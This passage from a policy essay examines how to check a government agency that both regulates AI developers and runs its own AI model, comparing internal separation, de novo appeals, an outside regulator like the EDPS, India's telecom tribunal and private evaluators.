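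Case files are easier to separate. Agencies that handle classified information already limit each file to people who need it and record who opens it, so the Authority could use the same system to keep its operators out of case files.

Shared test software is a bigger problem because a mistake in it can mislead both teams. If the scoring tool counts every answer in Spanish as a refusal, and 1 percent of the model's answers give harmful help in Spanish, a model that refuses 98.3 percent of requests would score 99.3 percent. The engineers who trained the model would get the same score from the same tool, so neither team would have a reason to investigate. The teams could still share most of the software if the testers kept their own questions and someone outside both teams checked a sample of the answers by hand.

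Testers with a separate budget still depend on the operators if they have to ask them for computing time. Suppose the Authority has 1,000 AI chips and is using 900 of them for two months to train its next model. A full safety test needs 500 chips for four days. On the remaining 100 chips, the test would take 20 days, and the model under suspicion would stay in use throughout. The testers could ask the operators to pause the training, but the operators would then control the timing of their own inspection. Guaranteeing the testers 500 chips for several days each month would be better, though it would waste some capacity, or at least interrupt some training runs.

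A complete ban on contact between testers and operators would make the tests worse. Testers may need to ask which version of the model is running, or whether a safety filter was switched on. They could ask in writing and keep the answers in the case file, so that a later reviewer could see whether an operator tried to influence the result. For a classified test, the reviewer would need a security clearance and should not belong to either team.

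The Authority could still publish its rules on who decides, who may not take part and how the two teams may communicate, even if the test results are secret. The court's copy of the memorial note had some names removed, but it was still clear how the arrangement worked.

An internal unit with the power to switch off a model could also be useful, but its rules should avoid the two weak points in the FAA's arrangement. The unit should test the Authority's existing models as well as new ones, and operators should not be able to close a case by accepting the risk themselves. The Authority could also publish the date of each yearly test. This would reveal nothing about a model's abilities, but it would let outsiders notice a skipped review before an accident.

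Separate reporting lines are the least promising option. The testers might answer to a chief inspector and the operators to a chief engineer, but both answer to the Authority's director, just as the FAA's two branches answer to its administrator. The director in turn depends on a president or minister. In the United States, the staff of the Commerce Department's testing centre have already been asked to report informally to a White House office.

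A written ban on political pressure would still be worth having, because it would give a tester a legal reason to refuse an instruction and perhaps something to show a court. That may be enough in a routine case about an unimportant model. But if the testers found a serious danger in a model that the president had just praised as proof of American leadership, the president could replace the director the following week without breaking any rule about private contact, and the next director would know that the finding was the reason.

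## Appeals, outside regulators and separate agencies

A president who can replace the Authority's director has less power over a judge, or over a regulator that reports to someone else. Legislators can let the Authority decide and give an outsider the power to correct its decisions, or they can take the decisions away from the Authority.

### How much a reviewer may change

In de novo review, a second body decides the case afresh, without deferring to the first. In deferential review, which LabMD faced, the second body upholds any reasonable decision.

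If the Authority fails Alder's model because of its worst run, when its average would have passed, a deferential court will probably accept the decision because either reading of the rule is reasonable. Deferential review therefore does little to correct structural bias, which can most easily affect choices between reasonable readings.

In American courts, deference to the Authority also depends on who wrote the rule. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges have interpreted statutes for themselves, so they would decide what the 99 percent rule means if Congress had written it. If the Authority wrote it, they may still accept the Authority's reading. In either case, they normally defer to the Authority on the test results.

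Suppliers already get a fresh hearing over unpaid bills under the Contract Disputes Act, and the judges in *Menarini* accepted an agency's fine because a court could re-examine it. In an AI case, the reviewer needs its own test questions and access to the model as well as the file. If nine-tenths of the Authority's test requests are blunt, its scores mostly reflect how the model handles blunt requests, and a reviewer who relies on those scores can't correct for that.

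### An illustration of one-sided appeals

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The agency sees only each model's score on a test, where higher scores mean more dangerous behaviour. Models that comply with the safety rule score 0 on average and models that break it score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

A neutral agency would put its cut-off at 1, halfway between the averages for safe and unsafe models. It would then fail 15.9 percent of safe models and clear 15.9 percent of unsafe ones, because that share of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation to one side of the average. A biased agency might use a cut-off of 1.5 for its own model and 0.5 for its rivals' models.

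| Whose model | Cut-off | Unsafe versions cleared | Safe versions failed | Safe versions still failed after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's, before a neutral agency | 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | Not applicable |
| The agency's own | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% (nobody appeals) |
| A rival's | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | About 15.4% |

The last column assumes that appeals correct half of the wrongful findings against rivals. The agency still clears 30.9 percent of the unsafe versions of its own model, because nobody appeals a clearance. A researcher who looked only at how often safe rivals failed after appeal would find a rate slightly lower than a neutral agency's, and might conclude that the agency was fair.

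De novo review would clear almost half of the safe rivals that the agency had failed here, if the reviewer applied the neutral cut-off to the same scores and so passed every rival that scored between 0.5 and 1. But some unsafe rivals also score in that range, so the share of unsafe rivals that pass would rise from 6.7 to 15.9 percent. Appeals by companies can only make the system more lenient. That is fair to the rivals, but no comparable process makes the agency stricter with itself.

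A second test would reduce both kinds of error. If the reviewer retested each failed rival and compared the average of its two scores with a cut-off of 1, fewer than 8 percent of safe rivals would still fail, and fewer unsafe ones would pass than if the reviewer used only the old score.

### Who could appeal against a clearance

People whom the Authority's model might harm have the strongest claim to appeal, but American courts would probably turn many of them away. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law on secret surveillance. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their own communications. Patients whose hospital relies on the Authority's model would face a similar problem if the Authority kept its test results secret.

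Alder would be a more capable challenger. It has engineers who can find the fault and lawyers who can argue about it, and it gains customers if the Authority's model fails. It might also file weak appeals to keep a competitor's product off the market, so the law would need a way to dismiss those quickly. Alder would sometimes choose not to appeal, because its own model may well have the same fault.

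Campaign groups have less at stake commercially. European environmental law lets qualifying groups challenge decisions about major projects, and a small charity took the British government to court over the Holocaust memorial. The charity knew about the memorial because planning applications are public, but agencies give no such notice when they update their software.

In England and Wales, anyone can ask the Attorney General to refer certain criminal sentences to the Court of Appeal as unduly lenient, and the Attorney General decides which requests have merit. A legislature could appoint a similar official for AI, with a security clearance and the right to read the Authority's files. The Authority's own testers could then send that official cases, since they would know about failed runs that no campaign group would hear of.

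The most reliable arrangement is automatic review, which doesn't depend on anyone appealing. The law could require an outside body to approve every clearance of the Authority's own model before it takes effect. In the illustration, a body that applied the neutral cut-off to the same scores would reduce wrongful clearances from 30.9 to 15.9 percent. If it checked a random quarter of the clearances, the rate would fall only to 27.1 percent, although the agency might stop using its lenient cut-off if it expected some checks. Automatic review would not make the Authority run tests it had skipped, so the law would also have to set dates for testing.

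### A regulator for the government's own AI

The European Union has a separate authority enforce the AI Act against its own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which has supervised those institutions' handling of personal data for two decades, is now the only body with this role, according to Parisini (2025), in *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs*.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees about 80 bodies, including the European Commission. Its two-year plan, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), lists powers to inspect premises without warning, order a system's withdrawal and impose penalties. Fines are probably the weakest of these powers, because Article 100 of the AI Act caps them at €1.5 million and they only move money within the EU's budget. An order to withdraw a system would hurt an institution much more.

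The Supervisor isn't wholly independent of the bodies it oversees, because three of them choose the head of the office. The Commission draws up a list of candidates, and Parliament and the Council of member states appoint one of them for five years. But dismissing the Supervisor takes a decision of the EU's Court of Justice. American commissioners have had much less protection since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

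The office started gently, writing to the institutions before the Act's ban on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025 to ask them to check for banned systems and report back. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, the current Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2026), told members of the European Parliament he was pleased that the institutions had reported none. This is weak evidence that there were none, since the institutions were judging themselves. A voluntary survey in 2025 found more than 100 AI systems in use or under development, and the EDPS says one of its main challenges is finding enough staff and money to supervise hundreds of systems.

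The Supervisor has a conflict of its own. For some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance, the office may have to certify a system before an institution uses it and then police the same system. If it finds a fault, it may have to admit that it should not have certified the system. It plans to separate the two tasks internally. It has already put its AI staff and data-protection staff in different units, though both answer to the same Supervisor.

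The Supervisor's powers may also have a gap, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If the Commission trained such a model, the Supervisor could judge the tools that institutions built with it, but it is less clear who would judge the model itself.

### The Commission and Microsoft 365

The Supervisor has not yet had a major public case under the AI Act, but its data-protection work shows how it treats a powerful institution. In May 2021 it began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, its everyday office software.

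In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the European Commission had broken several data-protection rules in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough what personal data Microsoft could collect and why, and the Commission had not properly protected data that left Europe. According to *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), the EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it until December 9 to fix the problems and stop sending data to countries without adequate protection. The EDPS allowed nine months partly to avoid disrupting the Commission's work.

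An internal unit would have found this harder. The Supervisor's staff would not have had to replace the software if the Commission lost it, and their careers did not depend on the Commission's managers. Both losing parties sued, the Commission in May 2024 to annul the decision and Microsoft in a separate case, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*.

The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission had rewritten its contract, given Microsoft binding instructions and limited the countries that could receive data (Wiewiórowski, 2025, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*). Microsoft had also moved more data processing to Europe. The Commission could justify the few remaining transfers to countries without adequate protection as serving important public interests.

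The evidence for this clearance came largely from documents that the Commission had submitted, and some critics thought the decision too generous. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* reports that a few weeks earlier, a Microsoft executive had told a French inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee to keep European data from the US government. The question was about French citizens' data, not the Commission's contract, so the answer does not prove the clearance wrong. But it is a fair reason to doubt how much a contract can achieve, since an American court can order Microsoft to hand over data regardless of the contract. Crowell & Moring's *Cloud GDPR risks highlighted by European Commission ruling over Microsoft 365 use* also notes that the clearance covered only certain provisions of the data-protection law.

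The finding against the Commission led to two lawsuits. The clearance mainly helped the two parties that had sued, and anyone else would have had to learn what was in the contract before challenging the clearance. An outside regulator removes much of the operator's bias, but there is still no obvious party to challenge a clearance.

### The Supervisor's own chatbot

The Supervisor's staff also use AI, and their supplier is the Commission, an institution that the Supervisor judges. In a privacy notice, the EDPS (2026) says that its staff may use GPT@EC, the Commission's chatbot service, in all their work, including investigations and enforcement. Some of the service's models come from OpenAI, through Microsoft's cloud. Wiewiórowski addressed the letter closing the Microsoft case to the Commission department that runs the service.

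This conflict is mild. The staff use the chatbot for tasks such as summarising documents and improving drafts, so they could probably manage without it for a few weeks. The Commission's system encrypts their conversations so that even its administrators cannot read them. Staff must check what the chatbot writes, and may not let it make decisions with legal effects on people.

The notice also tells people that they can complain about the Supervisor's use of their data to the office's own data protection officer or to the supervisory authority, which is the Supervisor. The same problem arises under the AI Act, because Wiewiórowski accepts that the office is subject to the Act and no other authority enforces it against EU bodies.

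A complainant may still be able to go to the EU courts, but a cheaper solution would be for the law to let a national regulator, such as the Dutch or Irish one, stand in for the Supervisor on complaints about the Supervisor's own AI. There would be few such cases, so the national regulator would not need many extra staff.

### India's telecoms tribunal

India created the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in 1997, when private companies were beginning to compete with the state's telephone services. At first TRAI made rules, monitored companies and decided disputes between them. In 2000 Parliament moved the disputes to a new tribunal, which began hearing cases in 2001. Parliament made the change partly because TRAI combined these tasks, according to a study from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

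The tribunal hears disputes between companies, disputes between a company and the government that licenses it, and appeals against TRAI's decisions. Groups of consumers can also bring cases against a company. This lets some of the people a company harms seek a remedy, but they cannot challenge every lenient decision TRAI makes.

The reform also changed who could lead the regulator. The 1997 law required TRAI's chair to be a senior judge, but the reform allowed a former top civil servant to do the job, according to a judgment on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian court decisions. That makes sense for a body that no longer decides disputes, but it allowed someone who had spent a career in government to make rules for state-owned companies and their private rivals. The government appoints the tribunal's members too, so it helps choose the judges in cases about its own companies.

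A dispute about port charges, the fees one telephone company pays to connect to another's exchange, shows another difficulty. Companies appealed against TRAI's 2001 rules on these charges in 2002 and 2003, and the tribunal upheld their appeals in spring 2005 (the dates are in a later ruling on Indian Kanoon). TRAI issued new rules in 2007. In May 2010 the tribunal told it to reconsider those too, and several companies and TRAI appealed to India's Supreme Court (judgment reproduced in Legal Authority, 2013).

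In December 2013 the Supreme Court held that the tribunal had no power to review TRAI's regulations. The tribunal could review particular decisions, but anyone who objected to a regulation had to go to a High Court. By then the companies and the regulator had spent more than a decade arguing over the fees, much of it before the tribunal, which could not lawfully settle the question.

A separate AI tribunal could have the same problem. If it could review the Authority's individual decisions but not its regulations, the Authority might issue a regulation under which the worst run counts. The tribunal would then have to apply that regulation to Alder, even if the Authority had written it after seeing Alder's results. A statute could prevent this by letting the tribunal refuse to apply a test rule that the Authority adopted after testing the model in the case.

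### Private evaluators

A legislature could also let private experts do the testing. Under pending American bills, licensed verification organisations would examine companies' models. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and California passed a voluntary system for recognising evaluators in September 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

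Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private governance bodies should compete. The government would authorise several of them, and each could try its own standards. Developers who joined would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly, which is a reasonable worry when the technology changes this fast.

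But evaluators can also compete by being lenient, since developers would choose and pay them under most of these plans. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This might work well for Alder but would work less well for the Authority, since governments usually pay for accidents from taxes, not insurance, and no insurer could cover the worst disasters.

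Kalkar and colleagues would keep the evaluators but change who hires them. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign an evaluator to each case. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own. The administrator would pay evaluators for finished stages of work, with no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults. An evaluator that could not get enough information could report that instead of guessing, so a company would gain nothing by hiding evidence.

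This is a good answer to the question of who pays. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in evaluating AI, a field that would gain a steady income from a compulsory fund, but their argument is still sound. A harder problem is that evaluators and developers often share friends, former employers and opinions about which risks matter. Assigning evaluators at random does not solve this if they all come from the same small professional circle.

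These plans are mostly about companies' models. When the model belongs to the Authority, the Authority is like a developer choosing its own evaluator, and it may also license the evaluators. An early federal draft would have had the Commerce Department's testing centre license them. An evaluator that failed its licensing body's own model would risk its whole business. The legislature's auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States, could hire the evaluator for these cases, and some other body should decide whether the evaluator keeps its licence.

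*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the organisation they are examining only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a well-chosen private evaluator could therefore miss a failed run that the Authority had deleted.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

The table compares the arrangements for an agency that both judges companies and runs a model of its own.

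| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo review | Little until someone appeals, then perhaps a full second test | Slow, unless the law sets deadlines | Judges and their experts need clearances |
| Outside regulator | Permanent skilled staff | Slow for contested cases, faster for routine checks | Works if the law gives it access to files |
| Separate tribunal | Permanent members, even if cases are rare | Often years | Can hold closed hearings |
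| Private evaluators | A fee for each test, from companies or the legislature | Can test before release | More people to vet, and more chances of a leak |

Slowness is the most serious problem for all of them except the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading lab's model releases. The Microsoft 365 case took 50 months, long enough for about 25 releases at that pace. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. If a tribunal took two years to decide Alder's appeal, the model would probably be out of use by the time it ruled.

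A slow appeal against a ban hurts Alder, because its model stays off the market in the meantime. But the Authority's model stays in use while someone appeals against its clearance, so the Authority has little reason to hurry. A court or tribunal therefore needs the power to suspend the Authority's model before reaching a final decision, at least if an independent test has found something dangerous.

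Cost depends mainly on the number of cases. A country with three or four frontier developers might not give a separate AI tribunal enough work to keep its members' skills up to date. Adding a few technical judges to an existing court would be cheaper, and those judges could hear other cases when there are few about AI. An outside regulator makes more sense where government bodies run many AI systems, as they do in the EU. Where only one agency runs a model, paying an evaluator for two thorough tests a year would probably be better value.

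Agencies often overstate secrecy as an objection to outside review. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, for example, hears complaints against the intelligence services. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain without first proving that it happened, and the tribunal can demand the services' files and hear evidence in private. A similar body could examine a classified AI test without publishing the questions.

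The tribunal's record is less reassuring. It opened in 2000 but first ruled against the intelligence services in February 2015, when it found that the rules under which they received intercepted messages from the United States had been unlawful. The campaign groups that brought the case knew what to complain about only because Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had leaked agency documents.
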